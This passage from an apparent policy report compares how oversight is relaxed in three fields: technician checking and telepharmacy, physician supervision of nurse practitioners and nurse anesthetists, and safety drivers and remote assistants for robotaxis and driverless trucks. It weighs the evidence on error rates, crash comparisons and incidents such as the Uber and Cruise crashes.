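| Iowa pilot | Seven community pharmacies over 18 months | 0.27% | 0.51% |
| Miller and colleagues | One pharmacy, with four-week measurement periods | 0.26% | 0.05% |
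| Andreski and colleagues | 12,891 pharmacist-checked and 27,447 technician-checked prescriptions | 0.16% | 0.01% |

The Iowa technicians' error rate was nearly twice the pharmacists', but the difference was not statistically significant. For errors that affected patient safety, the rates were much closer, at 0.07% for technicians and 0.05% for pharmacists. In the other studies, technicians did at least as well as pharmacists.

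The Wisconsin result probably exaggerates the technicians' advantage. Each technician had to check 1,000 prescriptions with at least 99.8% accuracy before checking independently, while pharmacists did not. Technicians also could not check compounded or mailed drugs, or any prescription for which someone had overridden the computer. The pharmacies reported their own results, and NACDS paid part of the cost. The rates imply only about 21 mistakes by pharmacists and three by technicians, so a few unreported mistakes could have changed the comparison considerably.

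The number of mistakes left after a check also depends on how many were made before it. If the person filling prescriptions makes one mistake in 100 and the checker catches 90% of them, one mistake in 1,000 remains. If filling improves to one mistake in 200, the same checker leaves one in 2,000. The share of mistakes a checker catches is therefore a more useful measure of checking. In the few hospital studies that reported it, technicians caught about 97% and pharmacists about 94%.

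The studies are good evidence that trained technicians can check ordinary prescriptions as accurately as pharmacists. They don't show that untrained technicians could do the same, or that pharmacies would use the saved time for patient care. At the one Wisconsin pharmacy with consistent records, dispensing fell from 62% to 14% of pharmacists' time, while patient care rose from 26% to 59%. But the organizers had chosen the participating pharmacies for their record of patient care, and the pharmacies had promised regulators that the purpose was not to cut staff, so a chain under pressure to save money might use the time differently.

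### The pharmacist on a screen

In telepharmacy, a technician fills the prescription at one site while a pharmacist supervises from another. The pharmacist typically sees the prescription, the label, a scan of the stock bottle's barcode and a photograph of the tablets, then approves the order and advises the patient by video. A sharp photograph can reveal a wrong tablet, but the pharmacist can't pick up the bottle and may not notice if the technician photographs one bottle and hands over another.

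The pictures can give a pharmacist more information than a quick look at a counter. Kaiser Permanente, a hospital and insurance group, told California's board that its technicians photograph vials, syringes and bags of cancer drugs as they prepare them. The camera can show the injected volume to a tenth of a millilitre, and the hospital stores the pictures with the patient's record. Kaiser also said technology such as barcode scanning had halved reported medication errors, although this doesn't show how much remote pharmacists contributed.

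Over 45 months in North Dakota, 14 remote telepharmacy sites reported mistakes in 1.3% of prescriptions, compared with 0.8% at eight ordinary pharmacies. Staff caught most of the mistakes before the patient received the drug. The difference is a reason for caution, but the sites reported their own mistakes, so those that reported more diligently would appear to perform worse. In a town that would otherwise have no pharmacy, the alternative to telepharmacy may also be a long drive or a mail-order service rather than an on-site pharmacist.

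States can allow remote clinical work without allowing the final product check to be done remotely. During the pandemic, California let pharmacists review and approve prescriptions from outside the pharmacy, but its waiver excluded final product verification. After the waiver expired, a 2023 law preserved remote review of hospital orders. The new law lets pharmacists practise outside a pharmacy, and the California State Board of Pharmacy has started writing rules for remote processing. A pharmacist needs only the right records to review a patient's drug list, but keeping the product check on site makes sense if the concern is a wrong tablet.

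Minnesota's current rule requires a supervising pharmacist to be in the same work area as the technician and to have "the ability to control" the technician's actions. The state's task force unanimously proposed removing both conditions while keeping the pharmacist responsible for what the technician does. It also proposed abolishing the ratio. Together, these changes could leave a pharmacist responsible for any number of technicians working where the pharmacist cannot intervene.

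## Physician supervision of nurse practitioners and nurse anesthetists

In many states, nurse practitioners and nurse anesthetists can now work without a supervising doctor, whereas pharmacy technicians still work under a pharmacist. A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with graduate training who diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs. A nurse anesthetist, also a nurse with advanced training, gives anesthesia and monitors patients during surgery. Doctors train for about twice as many years as nurse practitioners and earn about twice as much, according to Chan and Chen's *The Productivity of Professions* (2022).

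In most of the transport cases, new equipment arrived as the crew shrank, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Nurse practitioners and nurse anesthetists do the same job as doctors for less pay, with the same equipment and often in the same building, so researchers can compare the two groups directly. But that comparison may not tell legislators whether to require supervision, because a nurse could do worse than a doctor and still do no worse without a supervisor than with one.

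### Degrees of supervision

Under direct supervision, a doctor is present or close by and can take over. Under a collaborative agreement, the nurse signs a contract with a doctor who promises to be available for advice, often by phone, and may never meet the patients. Many agreements add chart review, in which the doctor reads some of the nurse's records after the visits. Under full practice authority, the law does not require a doctor's involvement, and the state nursing board regulates the nurse.

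The American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *State Practice Environment* classifies states as "restricted" if they require supervision, delegation or team management throughout a nurse practitioner's career. It classifies them as "reduced" if they require a career-long collaborative agreement or limit the settings in which nurse practitioners can do parts of the job.

By April 2022, when New York and Kansas changed their rules, 26 states had full practice authority, according to DailyNurse. By July 2026, AANP counted 27 states plus Washington, D.C., according to Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state*. CM&F Group's *NP Full Practice Authority in 2026* (2026) gives a looser count of about 30 states with "some form" of it, up from 22 in 2020, and lists New Jersey and Oklahoma among the states where nurses recently gained more authority.

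Wisconsin's law took effect on September 1, 2026. Reynolds (2026), in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians*, explains that to practice independently, a nurse must first work 3,840 hours as a registered nurse, then another 3,840 in an advanced role with a doctor or dentist immediately available. Each stage must last at least 24 months, so the quickest route takes four years of roughly full-time work. The nurse then needs malpractice insurance and the nursing board's approval, and must pay into a state fund for injured patients.

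The governor had vetoed earlier bills in 2022 and 2024. The version he signed added a longer supervised period, limits on invasive pain treatment, and a ban on titles that could lead patients to mistake a nurse for a doctor. The state medical society, which had opposed the earlier bills, then became neutral.

Independent nurses in Wisconsin may still need a doctor to get paid. Medicare, the federal health insurer for older Americans, covers nurse practitioners' services only if they collaborate with a physician, and health lawyers don't know whether it will accept the new arrangement. Employers can also keep requiring collaborative agreements.

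### What a collaborating doctor does

A collaborating doctor typically answers questions, takes referrals, reviews charts and agrees on which conditions and drugs the nurse will handle. The use and enforcement of these agreements vary, according to a research summary from AANP.

A nurse employed by a hospital often gets a doctor's signature on the supervision agreement as part of the job, but a nurse who opens a clinic usually has to pay for it. Fees are private and vary widely. A fee of $1,000 a month, for example, would come to $12,000 a year, or $500 an hour if the doctor spent two hours a month on the agreement. The nurse must also find a replacement if the doctor retires or moves away. This arrangement gives the nurse little reason to ask for closer scrutiny and gives the doctor a reason to sign up several nurses.

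Some states set a quota for chart review. Missouri, for instance, has required nurses to submit at least 10% of their charts for review every 14 days. A nurse who sees 20 patients a day produces 200 charts in ten working days, so the doctor has to review 20. Reading them at three minutes each takes an hour, but a doctor who supervises only nominally can meet the quota in five minutes by skimming each chart for 15 seconds.

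Even careful chart review can miss serious mistakes. If a nurse practitioner has about 5,000 visits a year and makes a serious mistake in one of every 500, a random 10% sample will include, on average, one of those ten charts. The doctor may read it two weeks after the patient went home, and a symptom the nurse missed probably won't be in it. Chart review is better at revealing habits, such as prescribing too many antibiotics.

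Doctors can also take on more people than they can closely supervise. In 2021, Florida raised the number of physician assistants a doctor may supervise from four to ten, and stated no limit for nurse practitioners. *Emergency Physician Assessment of Productivity and Supervision Practices* cites this change and notes how little anyone knows about safe levels of supervision.

### Medicare's anesthesia rule

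Medicare requires hospitals to have a doctor supervise their nurse anesthetists. The supervisor can be an anesthesiologist or the practitioner performing the operation, and must be immediately available, according to the lawyer Remaley (2023). But *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010) reports that surgeons now largely defer to the anesthetist during an operation. Where the surgeon is the only supervisor, the supervision may have been nominal for a long time, because a surgeon repairing an artery can't also manage the patient's breathing.

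In December 1997 the agency that runs Medicare, now called the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), proposed leaving physician supervision of nurse anesthetists to state law, saying it lacked evidence to support a federal requirement. According to a comment letter from the American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology (AANA), the agency repealed the requirement in a final rule on January 18, 2001, then withdrew the repeal. A new president took office between the two decisions. That November, CMS compromised by keeping supervision as the federal default but letting governors opt their states out.

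To opt out of the supervision requirement, a governor must send CMS a letter attesting that the governor has consulted the state's medical and nursing boards, that opting out is in citizens' best interests, and that it is consistent with state law. AANA's *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt-Outs And November 13, 2001 CMS Rule* (2026) quotes CMS's promise to accept the letter "on face value". The opt-out takes effect when the governor submits the letter, and a governor can withdraw it just as easily. Montana's governor withdrew his state's opt-out in May 2005, then reversed that decision the next month.

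| Opted out | States |
|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | Iowa, Nebraska, Idaho, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Kansas, North Dakota, Washington, Alaska, Oregon, Montana, South Dakota, Wisconsin |
| 2009–2012 | California, Colorado (all hospitals only since 2023), Kentucky |
| 2020–2024 | Arizona, Oklahoma, Utah (some rural hospitals), Michigan, Arkansas, Wyoming (small hospitals), Delaware, Massachusetts |
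| July 2026 | Vermont, Ohio |

Twenty-seven states have opted out of the physician supervision requirement for nurse anesthetists, and Guam opted out in 2016. AANA's *Washington DC Removes Barriers to Timely Surgical Care* (September 2026) credited the city's mayor with removing barriers for nurse anesthetists.

An opt-out removes only the federal supervision requirement, so state law still applies and a hospital can still require supervision. California opted out in 2009, yet The Hospitalist reported that inspectors cited a surgical hospital in Modesto in 2023 and 2024 for violations that included letting nurse anesthetists practise beyond their scope.

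The two professions disagree even about how many states require supervision. AANA counts 45 states whose nursing and medical laws don't require it. The American Society of Anesthesiologists says nearly all states require "supervision or other oversight" (ASA, 2026). Both could be right, because AANA's figure falls to 33 when it also considers requirements for "direction" and hospital rules, and a duty to collaborate might count as oversight. Ohio replaced supervision with collaboration in June 2026, a month before its governor opted out, according to Becker's *More states are changing up CRNA supervision laws*.

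CMS waived the supervision condition nationwide early in the pandemic and restored it when the public health emergency ended in May 2023. Oklahoma, Utah, Michigan and Arkansas opted out in the meantime, so the condition did not return in full there. Many states also suspended their supervision rules for nurse practitioners. The waivers were a poor test of removing supervision, because hospitals were also postponing operations and treating unusually sick patients.

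In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the federal hospital system for veterans, began letting nurse practitioners work without physician supervision, regardless of state law. It excluded nurse anesthetists, saying that veterans did not face a broad shortage of anesthesia care. The VHA's researchers had reviewed studies of nurse anesthetists working alone and, according to ASA (2021), found no guidance in them on whether these nurses could safely manage more complex surgery.

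### Four operations at a time

Medicare's payment rules also limit how many operations one anesthesiologist can oversee. A doctor can bill for "medical direction" of up to four cases at once. To do so, the doctor must examine each patient beforehand, prescribe the anesthetic plan, take part in its most demanding stages, check in frequently, stay available for emergencies and provide care afterwards. Medicare then splits the fee equally between the doctor and the nurse.

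Medicare calculates the fee in units. Suppose an operation is worth 15 units, seven for its complexity and eight for two hours of work. An anesthesiologist who handles it alone earns 15 units. One who directs four such operations at once earns 7.5 for each, or 30 in total. If the doctor takes on a fifth, Medicare pays three units per case, plus one if the doctor was present when the anesthesia began, so the total falls to between 15 and 20.

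Anesthesiologists have a strong financial reason to direct four cases at once and refuse a fifth. Pharmacy ratios have no built-in financial penalty for exceeding them. Still, directing four cases leaves an average of at most 15 minutes an hour for each patient, and two patients may need the anesthesiologist at the same time. The limit also doesn't apply to a nurse anesthetist who works without medical direction and bills for the whole fee.

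ASA (2022) tells hospitals that Medicare and virtually all commercial insurers pay the same whether a doctor or a nurse gives the anesthetic. If so, a hospital or anesthesia company that replaces a doctor with a nurse keeps most of the savings. The insurer UnitedHealthcare has since tried to claim a share. In October 2025 it cut its payments to independently practising nurse anesthetists by 15% in all but eight states, according to Becker's *The biggest CRNA changes in 2025*.

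### Comparing states that opted out

CMS announced in 2001 that a federal research agency would compare anesthesia outcomes in states that opted out of the supervision requirement and states that didn't. As of July 2026, AANA knew of no sign that the study had begun. Dulisse and Cromwell, two health economists, made the comparison instead, with funding from AANA.

A study used a 5% sample of Medicare records from 1999 to 2005, covering 481,440 surgical hospital stays, including 68,744 in the 14 states that had opted out of the physician supervision requirement by 2005. It examined deaths in hospital and seven kinds of complication, adjusting for the patient's age, sex and race and the complexity of the operation. Deaths did not change significantly after states opted out. For nurse anesthetists working without an anesthesiologist in those states, the odds of a death were 0.65 times the odds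 for anesthesiologists working alone elsewhere before the opt-out, and 0.69 times afterward. For complications, the ratio went from 0.80 to 0.81.

Opting out barely changed who gave the anesthetic. Between 1999 and 2005, the share of operations in which nurses worked without an anesthesiologist rose from 17.6% to 22.5% in the states that opted out and from 7% to 12% in the others. In both groups, a surgeon may still have been nominally in charge. Nurses worked on simpler operations, and billing records capture differences in patients' health only roughly.

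Even with perfect records, the study was too small to detect a change in deaths caused by anesthesia. About 27,000 of the hospital stays came after a state had opted out, and nurses worked alone in roughly 6,000 of them. If anesthesia killed one patient in 10,000, those 6,000 stays would have included 0.6 such deaths. Doubling the risk would have added another 0.6, too few to detect among the 120 or so deaths from any cause. The study is reasonable evidence that opting out did not cause a large increase in deaths, but it is weak support for the economists' recommendation that CMS drop the supervision requirement in every state.

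Other studies favour anesthesiologists. ASA cites one that counted 2.3 more "unexpected dispositions", such as an unplanned hospital admission, per 100 outpatient procedures with nurse anesthetists. The study estimated that an anesthesiologist's direction cost an extra $31 per procedure, or about $1,350 for each such event avoided. That would be good value if the patients were comparable. *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, a review written for Britain's health service, describes the American studies as contradictory and the true effect as almost impossible to establish, because adjusting for differences between patients is so difficult.

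### Who happened to be on duty

Chan and Chen avoided this problem in their study of nurse practitioners, which covered 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020, after nurse practitioners there had become independent. The departments set their schedules months ahead, so the number of nurse practitioners on duty was largely unrelated to which patients came in. Patients were more likely to see a nurse practitioner on days when more were on duty.

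The economists compared patients who came to the same department at similar times on days with different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty. Patients' ages, illnesses and vital signs were much the same however many were working, which supports treating the schedule as a natural experiment.

| Outcome | Patients seen by nurse practitioners | Patients seen by doctors | Estimated effect of seeing a nurse practitioner |
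|---|---|---|---|
| Length of visit | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | 11% longer |
| Cost of visit | $813 | $978 | 7% higher |
| Preventable hospitalization within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | 20% higher |

Nurse practitioners do better on every measure in the simple averages because departments gave them healthier patients. The natural experiment reverses all three results. The 20% increase in hospitalizations is relative to the overall average of about 1.3%, or roughly 2.6 extra hospitalizations per thousand patients. Chan and Chen found no significant difference in deaths, but their estimate was consistent with anything from 3.4 fewer deaths per thousand patients to 1.1 more.

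One study calculated that sending a quarter of emergency patients to nurse practitioners would cost the Veterans Health Administration a net $129 million a year compared with using only doctors, even after accounting for nurse practitioners' lower wages. If those patients were the least complex quarter, the net cost would be about a fifth as much. Individual performance also varied greatly, and a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen doctor up to 38% of the time.

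The acknowledgements on the paper's title page list no funder. Chan is an economist and practising doctor who works part-time for the veterans' system. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2026, and the American Medical Association (AMA), which lobbies for doctors, said it "clearly demonstrates" higher costs and lower quality. Chan was more careful in an interview with the AMA's Smith, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, where he called a professional title a "coarse signal of productivity". *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* reports that the Emergency Nurses Association had objected to the study's methods in 2022.

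The study's main limitation for supervision law is that it has no supervised nurse practitioners to compare with the unsupervised ones. VHA emergency departments must also have at least one doctor on duty, so the results don't describe a rural clinic without one. Chan told the AMA that he would like to see research on whether supervision or collaboration narrows the gap.

Chan and Chen cite a 2025 study by Currie and Zhang, which found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than doctors in the VHA's primary care clinics. The nonphysicians mostly worked under supervision, since the data end in February 2017. Supervision may have closed the gap in performance, or the gap may have been smaller to begin with because primary care patients are usually less sick.

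### Trials and access to care

Randomized trials handle patient selection more simply. *Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting* (Butler, Kirwan and colleagues, 2026) found little to no difference between nurse-led and doctor-led care. The review analyzed 82 randomized studies and received no funding, according to Cochrane's *Nurses match doctors in delivering hospital care*. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports about 28,000 patients in 20 countries and a risk ratio for death of 1.03, where 1 means no difference.

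The trials averaged about 340 patients each. A trial would need roughly 65,000 patients to reliably detect a rise in preventable hospitalizations from 1.3% to 1.56%, about the size of Chan and Chen's result. The whole review included fewer than half that many, so the two findings may be compatible. The trials also covered many kinds of nurse, including registered nurses without nurse practitioner training, and took place in both hospital clinics and wards.

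Neither kind of study counts people who would otherwise have gone without care. *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, published in March 2026, compared states that abruptly adopted full practice authority with similar states that didn't. People in the states that adopted it had better access to care and used more of it, and their health may have improved modestly. This comparison is closer to the question legislators face, but it relies on a small group of states, where other things may have changed at the same time.

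### Why mixed evidence did not stop the change

Doctors argue that their longer training matters most when a routine case becomes unusual, and that nobody can reliably predict which cases will. Chan and Chen's results support this argument, since the gap was wider for complex patients. But a doctor who reads a tenth of the charts two weeks later isn't there when a case becomes unusual, so the argument supports having a doctor within reach much more than it supports requiring a signed agreement.

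Nurses argue that supervision requirements keep them out of places where doctors are scarce and protect doctors' incomes. AANA blames Medicare's rule on anesthesiologists who are "more motivated by securing higher payment for themselves". Anesthesiologists do earn more by directing four cases than by handling one, but nurse anesthetists also have a financial interest, because they can bill the whole fee when no doctor directs them. Melissa Croad, who lobbies for nurse anesthetists in Massachusetts, told Becker's that if they were "unsafe and killing people, we would know it" (*The rise in CRNA-only ASCs*). People would notice a disaster, but judging by Dulisse and Cromwell's numbers, even a doubling of a very small risk could go unnoticed. For the same reason, ASA can't show that the opt-out is a "failed experiment", as the head of its state advocacy task force calls it.

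Because the evidence was unsettled, much depended on who had to prove their case. European aviation regulators made manufacturers show that one pilot was as safe as two, while CMS let states opt out of its supervision requirement for nurse anesthetists if the governor sent a letter. *Assessing the impact of state “opt-out” policy* reports that most of the governors who had opted out by 2017 gave access to care as their main reason. A rural hospital with no anesthesiologist may have to stop performing surgery if a nurse anesthetist cannot work alone.

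The savings are also easier to see than the costs. A hospital knows exactly how much less it pays a nurse practitioner than a doctor. Chan pointed out that if a patient comes back two weeks later and needs a bed, a hospital that charges for each service gets paid again.

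## Safety drivers in robotaxis and trucks

Rules for self-driving vehicles often set out in advance how a company can stop using a safety driver, the person who sits at the wheel and takes over if the automation makes a mistake. The job was temporary from the start, so the dispute has mostly been about how much evidence a company needs before removing the driver.

### California's three permits

A company in California gets a permit to test with a safety driver, then one to test without a driver, then one to deploy its vehicles commercially. Rules adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each of the first two stages, or 500,000 for vehicles over 10,000 pounds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). At least 200,000 of the million miles required for heavy vehicles across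 both stages must be driven in California.

Meeting the mileage requirement can't show that a car is safe. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about a 1% chance of such a crash in 50,000 miles, and a car with several times that crash rate would probably pass too.

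The companies must also submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, covering at least 14 subjects. Before allowing deployment, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must find that the automation does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define this phrase. The performance standard gives the DMV wide discretion, including the power to revoke a permit later. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's utilities commission.

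Arizona and Texas never required these stages. Arizona's governor encouraged testing in 2015, and a March 1, 2018 order expressly allowed cars with nobody aboard if the company certified that they met certain conditions. Texas legalized driverless vehicles in 2017 and barred cities from adding their own rules. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorization for commercial driverless service, but it doesn't require a driver.

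Companies in both states used safety drivers anyway, because their vehicles weren't ready to drive alone. But the companies largely decided for themselves how many people to put in the car and how closely to supervise them.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the automation did. In late 2017 the company cut the crew to one. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

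The automation had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. It repeatedly changed how it classified her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash.

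The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the immediate cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers badly, and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. The NTSB criticized Arizona's oversight of testing as well.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She could have braked, so she was not purely a "liability sponge", but Uber had given her a long, dull monitoring job and removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone.

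Arizona suspended Uber's testing after the crash. The crash was a reason to distrust both safety drivers and the automation, but California still went ahead with driverless testing. It began accepting permit applications on April 2, 2018, fifteen days after Herzberg's death, and Waymo received the first permit that October.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running robotaxis without safety drivers in San Francisco when a human driver hit a pedestrian on October 2, 2023 and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) suggests that a human driver would probably have kept the car stopped.

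This is a better argument for having someone in the car than the Tempe crash, because the person would only have needed to realize that somebody might be under the car, which does not require quick reactions.

Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging when they first discussed the crash, and the department said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers but left in place its permit to test with safety drivers. California could therefore require safety drivers again in one company's cars without changing the law for other companies.

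Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. It settled with the injured woman for roughly $10 million, and California regulators fined it for not being fully truthful with them. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors closed the company that December. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

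Waymo publishes the largest comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates. It takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must send to federal regulators, and estimates human crash rates from police records and traffic data for the same areas. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, it also adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human rate.

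The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, did an independent study, which it summarizes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed companies' crash reports and kept only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a third comparison, which the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo made using insurance claims.

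| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims |

Waymo employees wrote much of the research behind the company's figures, but journals have reviewed the methods and anyone can download the data. IIHS also got nearly the same result for injury crashes. The differences in crash rates between Waymo and human drivers are too large to be explained by modest errors in matching roads or adjusting for unreported crashes.

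The results vary by city, however. IIHS found a 76% lower crash rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and includes little driving in snow by either Waymo or human drivers.

The human average also includes people who are drunk or exhausted. Waymo says no public data allows a similar comparison with taxi drivers, the people its cars are most likely to replace. A New York group claimed that Waymo had more serious crashes than the city's for-hire cars, but Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, says this is wrong.

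Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show much about their death rate. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving safety, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that this would take about a billion miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few to detect even a halving of the risk. Waymo agrees that it lacks the miles to judge fatalities separately.

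These figures are still far stronger than the evidence for removing a pilot or a train conductor, but they cover only one company. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't volunteer their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash each group has, so it can include every company but can't measure how often any of them crash.

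The comparisons also don't measure how a safety driver would affect safety. A driverless Waymo could be safer than an ordinary car and still have some crashes that a person at the wheel would prevent. That person might also cause other crashes by taking over unnecessarily.

### Helping from a distance

Companies that remove the driver still employ people to help their cars. If a Waymo car's software cannot identify a clear way around an unusual obstacle, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and suggests a path. The software can accept or reject the suggestion. Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before the assistant answers.

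Tesla's remote staff can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies. Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving trucks, told the senator that its remote staff can only advise. If nobody answers, its trucks are supposed to stop somewhere safe.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to its paper *Advice, not control*. Waymo provided 400,000 rides a week at the time, which works out to about 34 rides for each hour an assistant worked.

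The ratio of remote workers to cars determines most of the savings from removing the driver. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and each car is in service for 12 hours a day. At Waymo's rate of 19 rides per car per day, a safety driver adds about $13 to the cost of each ride. One remote worker for every three cars would add about $4. According to Human Progress, that was roughly the rule in China before regulators loosened it. Waymo's 70 assistants would add about 60 cents.

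Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the cars but don't watch them, so its figure isn't a supervision ratio in the usual sense. They can't help a car that fails to detect a problem. The Cruise car had assessed its collision incorrectly and would not have sent a request to check whether someone was underneath it.

A remote worker can also give bad advice. The NTSB found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The companies had assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous suggestions.

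High ratios of cars to remote staff also depend on cars needing help at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars simultaneously sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights. Waymo said the backlog delayed some responses and contributed to congestion. A safety driver in each car would have avoided the backlog, though most would have had nothing to do on an ordinary day.

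All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene, and his report found no federal standards for this work. California's new rules require a permit for people who drive remotely, but Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that regulators dropped a plan to require one for remote assistants, who need only a driver's licence. Regulators can't judge whether one assistant for every 43 cars is enough without knowing how often the cars need help.

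### Trucks and the human-operator bills

Removing the driver from a truck saves wages and lets the truck run for more of the day. Federal rules generally let a truck driver drive for 11 hours before taking 10 hours off, so a truck that needs no driver could cover nearly twice the distance in a day. Requiring an observer to stay awake in the cab would largely cancel that gain.

California barred self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 2026. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, wanted a human to stay aboard if the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban. In 2023 and 2024, legislators passed bills requiring a human safety operator, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. He argued in 2023 that the DMV already had enough authority to regulate the trucks.

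The DMV lifted the ban in its April 2026 rules. According to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026), it gave the first testing permits to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak in August, days after the Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed. The companies must still complete the stages in order, so these trucks start with a safety driver.

Aurora launched driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, with an observer in the back of the cab on some trips. Within weeks, PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put someone in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although it said the truck could operate safely without the person. Texas law did not require an observer, but Aurora depended on PACCAR, which had its own reputation and liability to protect.

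Aurora launched a second generation of trucks in July 2026. Roush, the company fitting them out, aims to be completing 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). Some trucks in Texas now run with no backup driver (Mogg, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, 2026). Kodiak still had an observer on its Dallas–Houston route in September but planned to remove observers by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026).

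The safety record of these trucks is still very short. Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), while Waymo's cars had driven more than 600 times as far. Waymo's results are also weak evidence of how safe trucks are, because trucks are much heavier and do most of their driving on freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes.

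### Who puts out the warning triangles?

A federal rule written for human drivers nearly kept them in trucks. If a truck breaks down on a highway, the driver must put out three reflective triangles or other warning devices within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the devices go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so Reason's *Will Democrats End New Hampshire's Seat Belt Freedom?* called the rule a "de facto requirement for human drivers".

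In 2023 Waymo, which then had a trucking programme, and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) for an exemption that would let autonomous trucks use flashing lights on the cab instead of roadside warning triangles. The law required the companies to show that the lights would probably be at least as safe as the triangles. FMCSA refused in December 2024, and FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* reported that the agency wanted more data.

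Aurora sued in January 2025. That October, under a new administration, FMCSA granted a temporary waiver, and Aurora said it would drop the lawsuit (CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*). Other companies can also use the waiver, and Kodiak has joined it. Under FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025), companies using the waiver must report within five days any crash that happens while the lights are on or should have been on. The reports could provide some of the evidence that was missing in 2024, though a small fleet won't have many such crashes.

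Aurora has since applied for a five-year exemption that other companies could also use. It argues that the lights are safer because nobody has to walk beside fast traffic. A truck owner quoted by CDLLife objected that triangles still work if a truck loses all electrical power. Both points are reasonable, though a backup power supply could address the second. Neither has much to do with whether a person should drive the truck, so a rule about triangles is a poor way to settle that question.

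### Attempts to bring drivers back

Federal law does not generally require a safety driver in a robotaxi. Federal regulators set vehicle standards and collect crash reports, while states mostly decide who must be aboard. In February 2026 Waymo was still asking Congress for a national framework.

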